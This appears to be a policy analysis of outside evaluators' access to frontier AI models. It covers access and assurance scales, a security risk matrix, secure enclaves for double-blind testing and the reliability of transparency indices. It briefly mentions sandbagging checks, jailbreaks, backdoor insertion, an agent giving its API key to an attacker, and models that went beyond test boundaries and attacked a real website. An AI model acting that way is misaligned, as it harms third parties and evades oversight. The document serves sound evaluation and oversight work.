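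Each higher Access Level allows new evaluation methods. For example, an evaluator who can see the safety classifiers' responses can tell whether a filter blocked a prompt or the model refused it. Each higher level also exposes more of the developer's secrets, since outsiders can use token probabilities to work out some details of a model's architecture.

The second dimension, model information, covers four subjects. Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure on each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. "Dual-use" information has both peaceful and harmful uses, and "scaffolding" is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

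| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | topics and sources left out; dual-use topics included; areas covered by safety training | how much of the data is dual-use; estimates of how much got past the filters | composition of the data in figures; methods of collecting and filtering it; controlled searches |
| Deployment | system prompt; the model's tools and permissions | details of its connections to tools and data; sampling settings | design of the scaffolding |
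| Internal evaluations | assertions about results, including conflicting ones | methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | full reports; transcripts of attacks on the model; analyses of safeguards |
| Safety mitigations | a list of measures, known vulnerabilities and types of incident tracked | error rates, thresholds and design of the filters | direct access to the classifiers; safety training data; rules on employees' access |

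They link each grade to a developer's priorities. A developer that cares most about secrecy would disclose the minimum, while one that cares most about accurate evaluation, or has good protections against leaks, would disclose everything in the last column. A scorer can ignore these motives and check only which items the developer disclosed.

Charnock and colleagues contrast short evaluations of roughly one to three weeks with longer ones of 20 business days or more. In a short evaluation, testers can run existing benchmarks and basic attacks, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer evaluations give them time to do both, but take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also change the model during a long evaluation, so that the version tested differs from the one it releases.

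They assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so that more days mean more hours of expert work. This assumption fails in comparisons between evaluators, since ten people working for five days supply 50 person-days, while two people working for 20 days supply only 40. The smaller team may still do better at work that can't be hurried, such as building a new test and correcting it after the first results, so a measure should record both calendar time and staffing.

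### What each level contains

The table below shows what each Access Level requires on the three dimensions. For model information, it gives the grade that best fits the items on each level's list.

| Dimension | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | queries; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; switching classifiers on and off | adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling algorithm, token probabilities and classifier responses | adds all activations, gradients and logits, a custom loss function and full access to classifiers |
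| Training data | minimal | minimal | mostly comprehensive |
| Deployment | minimal | substantial | comprehensive |
| Internal evaluations | minimal | substantial | mostly comprehensive |
| Safety mitigations | mostly substantial | mostly substantial | mostly comprehensive |
| Time | at least 20 business days | at least 20 business days | more than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the Code | best practice | state of the art | more innovative |

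Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit a larger jump, a model whose release depends on the evaluation results, or cases where privacy-preserving tools allow white-box testing without exposing the developer's secrets. They believe developers could already provide AL2, because API access, confidentiality agreements and similar safeguards can address most of its security risks.

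To draw up the taxonomy, they surveyed public evaluation reports, earlier forms of access, existing standards and published recommendations, and used research on open-weight models for more experimental methods. They then sorted the items into levels using the literature, discussions with experts and the Code's definitions. They don't say how many experts took part or how they resolved disagreements. They acknowledge that developers may privately grant access that public documents don't show, so the levels may not match current practice.

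The evidence for the levels is uneven. For AL2, they cite separate precedents for fine-tuning, control over sampling, and token probabilities, but no arrangement that combined all three. They found no developer that had given evaluators more information about training data than AL1 requires, so they kept the same requirement at AL2. They placed white-box access at AL3 partly because, as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted it on a closed model. That may no longer be true, given later work on model internals at OpenAI.

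### Whether AL1 is the minimum under the Code

Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as the minimum access signatories must give. Part of their argument is persuasive. The Code clearly requires access to the least restricted version and its chain of thought after release. Giving evaluators the same access before release probably carries similar security risks and costs, so it would be odd to withhold it from the more important pre-release assessment.

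Other parts of the Code suggest that the minimum is often higher. AL1 corresponds to best practice, but the first recital says that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, which corresponds to AL2. AL1 also doesn't include fine-tuning, although the Code gives fine-tuning attacks as one example of how to test safety mitigations. Charnock and colleagues partly accept this, saying that best practice may not be enough for compliance and, in their discussion of AL2, that evaluators may need fine-tuning to test safeguards.

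AL1's suggested uses also overlap with an exemption. A developer may not need outside evaluation if a minor update makes a model no more capable or dangerous than its predecessor. The duty to get outside evaluation applies mainly to models that add risk, and the paper's advice would be to use AL2 for many of them.

AL1 may require more than the Code in one respect. Charnock and colleagues infer from Measure 3.5 that developers probably have to provide checkpoints. But the measure covers the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations, and does not mention checkpoints. A developer could comply with Measure 3.5 and still fall short of AL1 by keeping its checkpoints private.

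An arrangement's Access Level is poor evidence of whether it is legal, because the access needed under the Code depends on the risk and the method of evaluation, while the levels are fixed lists. Charnock and colleagues call the levels "descriptive" and say that people may reasonably interpret the Code in different ways.

### Time and the bottom of the scale

The levels are cumulative, so the sets of items they require are nested (R₁ ⊂ R₂ ⊂ R₃). An arrangement reaches a level only if it includes every item in that level's set.

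Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the model for a week or less before release. A week is five business days, a quarter of what AL1 requires, so the arrangement would fall below AL1 even if Anthropic had provided full white-box access and every internal document.

The scale has no level below AL1, so a developer that gives evaluators all its model's internals for 15 business days is grouped with one that allows no outside testing before release. The taxonomy includes "no external access before deployment" as a category of model access, but the levels start above it. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluations often last much less than 20 business days, so the levels may not distinguish between many of the arrangements people most want to compare.

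This problem arises because AL1's black-box access reflects what developers have done, while its 20 days come from the Code and are a target that developers often miss. The target may well be right, but calling the package "best practice" could lead readers to think that leading developers already provide it.

The time requirements also differ little between the upper levels. AL1 and AL2 both require at least 20 business days, and 21 would be enough for AL3. But Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators at AL1 have "minimal time" and can't design or rerun tests, while those at AL2 benefit from "longer evaluation windows". Elsewhere they argue that 20 business days is long enough to design, debug and run tests properly. A scorer who relied on the written descriptions could put a one-week black-box test at AL1, while one who used the lists would put it below AL1.

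### Labels that don't match the lists

The authors summarise AL1 as black-box access with "minimal information" and AL2 as grey-box access with "substantial information". Neither summary is quite accurate. AL1 requires information about the error rates, performance and design of safety filters, which the taxonomy grades as substantial. The authors had a good reason to require it, since evaluators can't easily judge how well a safeguard works without knowing what it does. AL2 requires only minimal information about training data.

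The taxonomy and the Access Levels also place some items differently. Filter thresholds, the scores at which a classifier blocks a prompt or answer, count as substantial information in the taxonomy but appear only at AL3. Partial access to activations counts as grey-box in the taxonomy, but AL2 does not include it and AL3 requires full access. Being able to read activations from a few layers therefore does not count toward any Access Level.

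Clearer definitions could fix most of these faults. The authors could move misplaced items, rewrite the summaries and add levels below AL1. They expect to revise the levels as practice changes. Each revision would need a date or version number so readers could tell whether an evaluator's access had improved or only the definition had changed.

### Mixing levels by dimension

A harder problem is that the dimensions, in the authors' view, can't replace one another. They add that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access. If they are right, a single level hides which dimensions the evaluator fell short on, and that is what a reader most needs to know.

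They respond that developers don't have to provide the same level on every dimension or for every release, and can choose the combination from the taxonomy that suits the case. This is a sensible way to plan an evaluation, but it largely abandons the single level as a measure. Suppose an evaluator has token probabilities, fine-tuning and the other AL2 forms of model access, but only minimal documents and ten days. The evaluator would have AL2 model access, roughly AL1 information and less than AL1 time. Reporting all three results, which is essentially an access profile, is more informative than reporting "below AL1".

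A profile still needs rules for scoring incomplete lists. Suppose a developer provides all the model access listed in AL1, plus token probabilities but not fine-tuning. A strict scorer would put model access at AL1 because the AL2 list is incomplete. A lenient scorer might choose AL2 because token probabilities are grey-box access. The same difficulty arises in each of the four subjects under information. For example, a developer might disclose its filters in detail but say almost nothing about its training data. If scorers named the missing items, readers could see why their results differed.

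Charnock and colleagues propose the levels without reporting a trial in which several people scored the same arrangements. Such a trial would be fairly cheap. Scorers could work independently from the same 20 or 30 descriptions, grade each dimension separately and mark anything left unclear. Researchers should report the results by dimension, because agreement on the overall level could be misleading. If 18 of 20 evaluations lasted less than 20 business days, scorers could place all 18 below AL1 just by counting the days, even if they disagreed completely about model access and information.

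## Grading access by the assurance it supports and by the security risk it brings

Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels grade an arrangement by what the evaluator receives. Two other proposals from 2026 grade access by its consequences. The AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) describe how much confidence an audit can support. The Access–Risk Matrix from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, describes the security problems each type of access could cause.

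### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose the assurance levels for audits of a developer's safety and security practices. Each level includes all the access from the levels below it. In the table, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough, and sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Evidence auditors gather | Feasible from (January 2026 estimate) |
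|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions; chain of thought; logits; control of safety classifiers; some internal documents and attestations | private tests; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | months at least | grey-box access to key systems; removal of all mitigations; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; records of decisions, incidents and computing use | repeats of some internal tests; checks for sandbagging; checks that the tested model is the deployed one; interviews across departments | early to mid-2026 |
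| AAL-3, high | several years | white-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | continuous monitoring; study of model internals; searches for undisclosed training; review of major decisions as they happen | possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections of sites | work by several independent teams; physical tests of hardware; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification tools themselves | possibly late 2027 |

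At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. They might report that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They could easily miss abilities that only sophisticated methods reveal, and they would miss deliberate concealment. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can catch careless safety work and cherry-picked results. But they still assume that the company is not deceiving them and that the systems they sampled are typical.

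AAL-3 auditors can detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs, provided the company's records of computing use are adequate. A company that compromised the monitoring equipment could still fool them. AAL-4 would be reliable even against a well-resourced company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took this standard from arms control and suggest that governments may need it to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

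The levels differ largely in how much of the company the auditors cover. An auditor can be right about the system it tested but wrong about the company's overall risk, because the company may use a riskier model internally, relax a filter after the test, or protect its public API well but store its weights carelessly. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors", and an AAL-1 audit rules out only some of them.

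They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, which only some very recent assessments have reached. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI in general and want the leading companies to move to AAL-2 soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

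### Why deep access does not guarantee high assurance

An assurance level depends on the auditors' methods, time and independence as well as their access. At AAL-3, for example, the company under audit can't pay the auditors.

A simple model shows how access and skill combine. Let a be the chance that a flaw is one the team's access would allow it to find, and s the chance that the team then finds it. The team detects the flaw with probability d = a × s. A skilled team with little access might have a = 0.4 and s = 0.9, and a weak team with a lot of access might have a = 0.9 and s = 0.4. Both have d = 0.36. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a serious flaw before the audit, and neither team raises false alarms. After a clean report from either team, the chance of a flaw is

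(0.2 × 0.64) / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8) ≈ 14%.

The two audits support the same assurance despite very different access, but skill can make up for limited access only up to a point. Even a perfect team with a = 0.4 would leave a 13% chance of a flaw, so the higher assurance levels require deeper access.

Researchers often need much less access to show that a problem exists than to rule it out. One repeatable jailbreak from an ordinary account proves that a safeguard can fail, but no number of failed attempts from that account would show that it can't. Brundage and colleagues accept that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Because the same access arrangement can support different levels of assurance for different claims, an audit report should state the level for each conclusion.

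The similar names are also easy to confuse. AAL-1 includes logits, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL2, so an AAL-1 audit may need more than AL1 access. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 access black-box, but elsewhere in the paper they class both logits and the chain of thought as grey-box.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out the matrix for outside evaluations of closed models. Its columns are seven categories of threat and one outcome:

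- model theft, by taking the weights or by training a copy on the model's outputs;
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model;
- model manipulation, such as inserting a backdoor;
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- credential compromise, the theft of passwords or keys;
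- access persistence, when access stays open after an evaluation ends and someone exploits it;
- weaponisation, the outcome in which someone uses the model to do real-world harm.

The rows are types of access. The paper gives their number sometimes as six and sometimes as seven, but the matrix has eight. In the table below, H, M and L stand for high, medium and low, and a dash means RUSI considered the combination not applicable.

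| Type of access | Theft | Recon-struction | Manipu-lation | Jailbreak | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Reading internals | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Changing internals | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
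| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that an attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means that the access meaningfully helps an attacker but is not the main mechanism. A low rating means that the access contributes indirectly or to a limited extent.

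Hurel and colleagues draw four main lessons from the matrix. Every type of access carries some risk, including black-box queries. Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest, while queries and evaluation results carry the least risk overall. Stolen credentials and lingering access make other threats worse, so developers and evaluators need to manage both in every evaluation. Finally, attackers can use training data to rebuild a model and evaluation data to find its weaknesses.

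The ratings support the point about changing internals, because that row has four high ratings, more than any other. They don't support the claim about the lowest risk, because configuration is the only row without a high rating, and it has as many medium ratings as the row for queries and fewer low ones.

### How RUSI assigned the ratings

Hurel and colleagues relied on expert judgement for the ratings, drawing on workshops, individual consultations, academic research and publicly reported incidents. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025, with participants from developers, evaluators, governments and civil society. Including those consulted individually, 39 experts contributed. They commented on drafts of the matrix between sessions, and taskforce members and other specialists reviewed the paper in early 2026. Google supported the project financially.

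The paper calls the ratings "merely indicative" and lists empirical validation as future work. It does not report individual experts' ratings or how closely the experts agreed, so the reliability of the matrix is unknown. In at least one place, the matrix seems inconsistent with another table in the paper. That table links tools and outside connections to credential compromise, since this type of access can include authentication tokens, but the matrix marks the combination as not applicable.

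RUSI's ratings measure how much a type of access contributes to a threat. They are easy to misread as expected loss, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by the damage it would do, but they measure neither of these. For example, accidental exposure is rated high both for a model's internals and for evaluation results. Adding up the ratings would treat the two as equal, even though leaking the weights could do far more damage than leaking a set of test scores.

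To reduce these risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls. Their suggestions for preventing theft include environments that block data exports, logs of evaluators' sessions and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. To protect credentials, they recommend hardware security keys, minimal permissions, monitoring for unusual activity and access that expires automatically. They make developers responsible for every technical control and treat most of the others as a joint responsibility. Their list has no entry for model manipulation, one of the main threats from the riskiest type of access, although it includes sandboxed fine-tuning as a defence against jailbreaks.

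### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about granting deeper access. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who obtains the weights has the finished product. Knowledge of a model's design is also valuable, and they cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. Training data may contain users' private information or expose the developer to copyright claims, and a leaked helpful-only model could help criminals.

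The danger has some precedent. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, though not necessarily through evaluators. A closer precedent is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023. Hurel and colleagues report that the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

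Meta had distributed copies of the weights, which most evaluations do not require. A controlled interface, such as the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe, greatly reduces the risk of theft, but evaluators can still learn secrets from what they see.

For documents and other sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues recommend methods that companies already use in mergers. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. A "clean team" can read confidential files while staying out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Different auditors can also examine different parts of the company. These methods depend on people keeping their promises, so they work best with a small number of vetted auditors.

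### Evaluators have secrets too

Controlled interfaces protect the developer, but usually let it watch the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues argue that an effective evaluation has to protect both sides. They define the problem with sets. Let Iₘ be what the model's owner knows and Iₑ what the evaluator knows. The owner wants to hide a private set Pₘ ⊂ Iₘ, and the evaluator wants to hide Pₑ ⊂ Iₑ. Each may also require information from the other, Rₘ ⊂ Iₑ and Rₑ ⊂ Iₘ. A mutual privacy problem exists when

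Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅.

Evaluators and developers each need something that the other wants to hide. An evaluator may need to see activations that the developer considers secret. A developer may want to check that the evaluator is following the rules, which could reveal the test questions.

If test questions leak into training data, a later model's score may reflect memory rather than ability. Questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. Methods can also need protection, because a developer that knows exactly what an evaluator measures can improve the score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's cars, which had software that detected the official emissions test and changed how the cars ran during it. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system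 throughout.

A promise not to log an evaluator's prompts helps, but evaluators may have no way to verify it. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

There are two main objections to giving evaluators this much privacy. One is that the public should be able to scrutinise evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could check evaluators' quality without publishing their tests. The other is that developers can give evaluators more help if they know the evaluators' methods, as Anthropic said after METR's audit. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access and better documentation could replace much of this help, although evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows. This reply is more convincing for a fixed set of questions,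 which a leak can ruin, than for exploratory work, where expert advice may be worth more than secrecy.

### How secure enclaves work

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an enclave can hide a model from its evaluator and the test from the model's developer:

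1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages. Anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when it shuts down.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both parties compare this with the fingerprint of the software they agreed on, most of which they can rebuild from public source code.
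4. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test. The enclave runs only code that both have approved.
5. The evaluator receives the overall results, and the enclave shuts down.

Either side can hide parts of its code if the software confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, including some of its closed-source firmware, and the software must have no serious vulnerabilities. The guarantee also depends on the manufacturer and the cloud provider not colluding. In the pilot that Trask, Messing and colleagues ran, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators could not count on the cloud provider to be neutral and relied more heavily on the chipmakers for protection.

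### What the pilots have shown and cost

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that makes the privacy software PySyft, tested a secure enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the test used public stand-ins for the secret material: GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes, but only 71 seconds of that was spent transferring files and computing results. The evaluator could still see the model's architecture, which would be unacceptable for many commercial models.

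In the 2026 pilot, AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google DeepMind say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method removes the need to choose between exposing the test and exposing the weights.

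These pilots show that two organisations can use an enclave to run a fixed test while keeping their secrets. They are much weaker evidence that enclaves can support a full audit. Red-teamers usually read each answer before choosing the next prompt, so overall results would not be enough for them. Very large models also run on many chips, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

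EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders could also use PySyft to examine a non-public training dataset without seeing sensitive information. That could help with audits of training data, which few evaluators can currently examine.

Enclaves appear to add little computing time. Both enclave reports cite a slowdown of less than 5%. Development has been expensive, however. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* reproduces a grant record from Open Philanthropy, which recommended $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves and PySyft. The cost of a single evaluation cannot be worked out from this grant. Most of the time in the 2024 pilot went on reaching agreement rather than on computing.

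### How well evaluators protect their access

Developers also need to know whether evaluators can keep secrets. METR, which published its security practices in February 2026, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can query it or see its answers. Staff practise responding to awkward questions about confidential work, and most systems accept logins only from approved devices. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of security controls at one point in time but not how well they work over a longer period.

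In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's API keys. As METR (2026) explained that August, a researcher had put an AI agent on a personal cloud server, and a bug had disabled the login page. An attacker found the server and asked the agent for its key. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was accustomed to heavy usage and spurious error messages, and it had no way to put a spending limit on the key.

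The key worked only with public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive ones. Dividing up access therefore limited the damage even though other controls had failed.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly looking for a way into frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its website. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive outputs. METR had taken the vulnerable service offline, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

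METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and added spending alerts where possible. Its account is unusually candid but still largely a self-assessment. An outside security firm hired by METR confirmed METR's findings on the stolen key. Several AI companies also saw the post before publication, which led to minor wording changes.

These incidents suggest that RUSI's division of responsibility is too narrow and that evaluators need technical duties too. RUSI assigns technical controls on credentials to developers, but both weaknesses were in systems run by METR or its staff.

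Evaluations can also endanger people outside both organisations. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the boundaries of tests at two outside partners. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI explained that the evaluator Irregular had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. RUSI's matrix has no column for this kind of harm, because it focuses on attacks and mistakes by people and largely leaves out misbehaviour by models.

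### Separate scores for access, assurance and risk

A single score for "depth" would hide the effect of security controls. Suppose one evaluator receives a copy of a model's weights, while another can run any test on the same model but must leave the weights on the developer's servers. Both have white-box access, so they should get nearly the same access score, but the risk of theft is much lower in the second case. If the second evaluator also has a more skilled team, its findings may support greater assurance.

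In response to the 2026 incidents, METR separated its public applications from its internal systems. This should have made leaks less likely without reducing what its evaluators could test, so a risk score should fall after such a change while an access score should stay the same.

Some controls reduce access. An enclave that returns only overall results prevents an evaluator from reading individual answers, and a ban on exporting data may rule out the evaluator's own tools. Scorers should therefore grade the access that remains after controls. They should grade risk both before and after controls, to show how much protection the controls provide. They should grade assurance separately for each conclusion, since it depends on the evaluator's skill, time and independence as well as on access.

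Of the three, risk has the least evidence behind it. Researchers could test RUSI's ratings by counting how often each type of access leads to an incident, but only if evaluators and developers report incidents consistently. If reporting is voluntary, an evaluator that discloses its near-misses, as METR did, would look less secure than one that does not.

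## What published indices of AI developers show about scoring reliably

Neither Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels nor RUSI's matrix came with figures on how closely different scorers agree. Such figures exist for a related task, scoring AI developers on how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, has appeared in 2023, 2024 and 2025. It is the main precedent for scoring developers from documents. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, so the term includes frontier models.)

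### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 32 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and labour, 33 cover the model itself, and 35 cover its distribution and use. Each developer's score is for one flagship model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

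Every indicator has a short definition and notes on what earns the point. For model size, for example, the developer has to give a figure accurate to at least one significant digit. Without that note, scorers might disagree about whether "hundreds of billions of parameters" was enough. Bommasani and colleagues chose yes-or-no scoring partly because a narrow criterion leaves less room for subjective judgement, and they usually rounded half-points up. The drawback of yes-or-no scoring is that a developer that barely meets the criterion gets the same point as one that gives a full account.

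Three indicators formed a group called "model access".

| Indicator | What earns the point | Developers that scored (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| External model access protocol | says where outsiders can apply, how the developer selects them and how soon they will get a decision | 5 |
| Black-box external model access | any reasonable way to query the model, even with query limits or restrictions on who qualifies, if these are transparent | 9 |
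| Full external model access | release of the weights, even with some transparent restrictions on who can get them | 3 |

The paper's text lists four developers that scored on the first indicator and leaves out Cohere. But the detailed results give Cohere the point, and the group's reported total of 17 out of 30 is correct only if Cohere is included. Readers can catch errors like this because the team published every score.

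These indicators separate developers that release weights from those that don't, but they do little to distinguish closed developers from one another. Google, Anthropic, Amazon and AI21 Labs each got one point out of three. The indicators give no points for access to token probabilities, fine-tuning or a helpful-only model, or for the length of an evaluation. A developer that let evaluators run any test on its weights through a controlled interface would score no higher than one that offered only an ordinary API.

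Several other indicators matter to outside researchers. Two cover access to training data. Another covers whether a developer has a procedure for sharing usage data, and none of the ten developers had one. Others cover version labels, change logs and appeals against penalties for breaking the usage policy.

The four indicators on third-party evaluation use two standards. Those for capabilities and risks require that an outsider has already done an evaluation and that the results are public, while those for limitations and mitigations require only that an outsider could do one. Nine developers scored on limitations but only four on risks. A confidential test before release would normally earn nothing on the risk indicator, however much access the evaluator had.

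### How closely the scorers agreed

The team used a fixed search procedure to collect what developers had made public by 15 September 2023. Two researchers then independently scored each developer on each indicator, producing 1,000 pairs of scores, and recorded a source and a written justification for every score. They agreed 85.2% of the time. They generally disagreed because one had overlooked something or the two had interpreted an indicator differently, and they settled these cases by discussion.

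Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is calculated as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items the scorers agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each says yes. The denominator is the largest possible improvement on chance, so κ is the fraction of that improvement the scorers achieved.

Suppose two scorers read the same documents and judge whether a developer granted each of 20 access items, with these invented results:

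| | Second scorer: granted | Second scorer: not granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer: granted | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| First scorer: not granted | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

They agree on 16 items, so pₒ = 16/20 = 0.80. The first scorer says "granted" 65% of the time and the second 55% of the time. By chance, they would both say "granted" on 0.65 × 0.55 = 35.75% of items and both say "not granted" on 0.35 × 0.45 = 15.75%, so pₑ = 0.515. This gives

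κ = (0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.59.

On a widely used scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch, κ values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". The 80% raw agreement in the example is therefore only moderate after accounting for chance. These labels are conventions, and in a small sample one changed score can change the label. If the second scorer had also said "granted" on one of the three items that only the first scorer credited, κ would have been 0.68, which is "substantial". With only 20 items, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the original result runs from 0.23 to 0.95. A useful trial would need many more items, from many different arrangements.

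The 2023 index had a kappa of 0.67, which Bommasani and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports 85.3% raw agreement on 1,400 pairs of scores. That is a kappa of about 0.7 if both scorers awarded points between 40% and 60% of the time.

These results show that trained scorers can apply a long list of narrow questions fairly consistently, but they are weaker evidence that scorers would agree about access. The kappa covers all 100 indicators, including easy ones such as whether a model accepts text or images, and only 30 of the 1,000 pairs in 2023 came from the model-access group. The scorers also belonged to the team running the index, so they may have shared an understanding of the indicators that isn't in the written notes. The 2024 paper suggests future editions could use scorers from outside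 the team, which would be a tougher test of the notes.

Weighted kappa is more suitable for graded scales, such as minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure, because it counts a disagreement between adjacent grades as less serious than one between the top and bottom grades.

### How developers contested their scores

In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues sent each developer its scores, with the sources and justifications, and gave it two working weeks to object. All ten replied, and eight contested specific scores. Their roughly 70 challenges produced a net gain of ten points across the eight developers. Many of the challenges turned out to be misunderstandings, which helped the team improve its definitions and justifications.

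In 2024, the process took several weeks and included emails and video meetings. Developers could also raise their scores by publishing new information during that time. This probably made the index better at encouraging transparency, but it meant the process was no longer just a check for mistakes.

An access scale should also let developers contest scores, because they know things that public documents leave out. But developers have much more reason to challenge scores that are too low than scores that are too high. Evaluators should therefore have the same right to object, since they know what access they received. Scorers could publish the scores from before and after this process and mark whether each change corrected a mistake or followed from new evidence.

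### Why editions are hard to compare

The average score on the transparency index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Neither the rise nor the fall is a reliable measure of how developers changed.

The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators and the same standards for earning a point, but the information now came from developers rather than from the researchers' own searches. Bommasani and colleagues asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 did. Information that developers had not previously made public added 14.2 points to the average, which would otherwise have been about 44.

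The new disclosures increased transparency, but they do not show that developers changed what they did. For example, the average score on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said they used no data workers from outside their organisation.

The model-access scores show the same problem. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs each gained one point in this group. All four already had the point for black-box access and still kept their flagship models' weights private, so the new point was almost certainly for describing how outsiders could apply for access. Researchers may have got clearer instructions but no deeper access.

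Self-reporting can also lower a score. In 2023, the team sometimes gave developers credit for information that they themselves didn't think met the standard. In 2024, it gave a point for an indicator only if the developer explicitly claimed to satisfy it. Developers also chose which flagship model to submit in 2024, so one could have picked its most transparent model instead of its most important.

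A change in the set of companies can also move an average. The score for outsiders' access to training data fell from 20% to 7% between the first two editions. In 2023, Hugging Face and Stability AI each earned both available points, for a total of 4 out of 20. In 2024, only the collaboration that included Hugging Face earned any, 2 out of 28. Stability AI had switched flagship models, but even if it had kept its two points, the score would have fallen to 14% (4 out of 28) because the index now covered 14 developers instead of ten.

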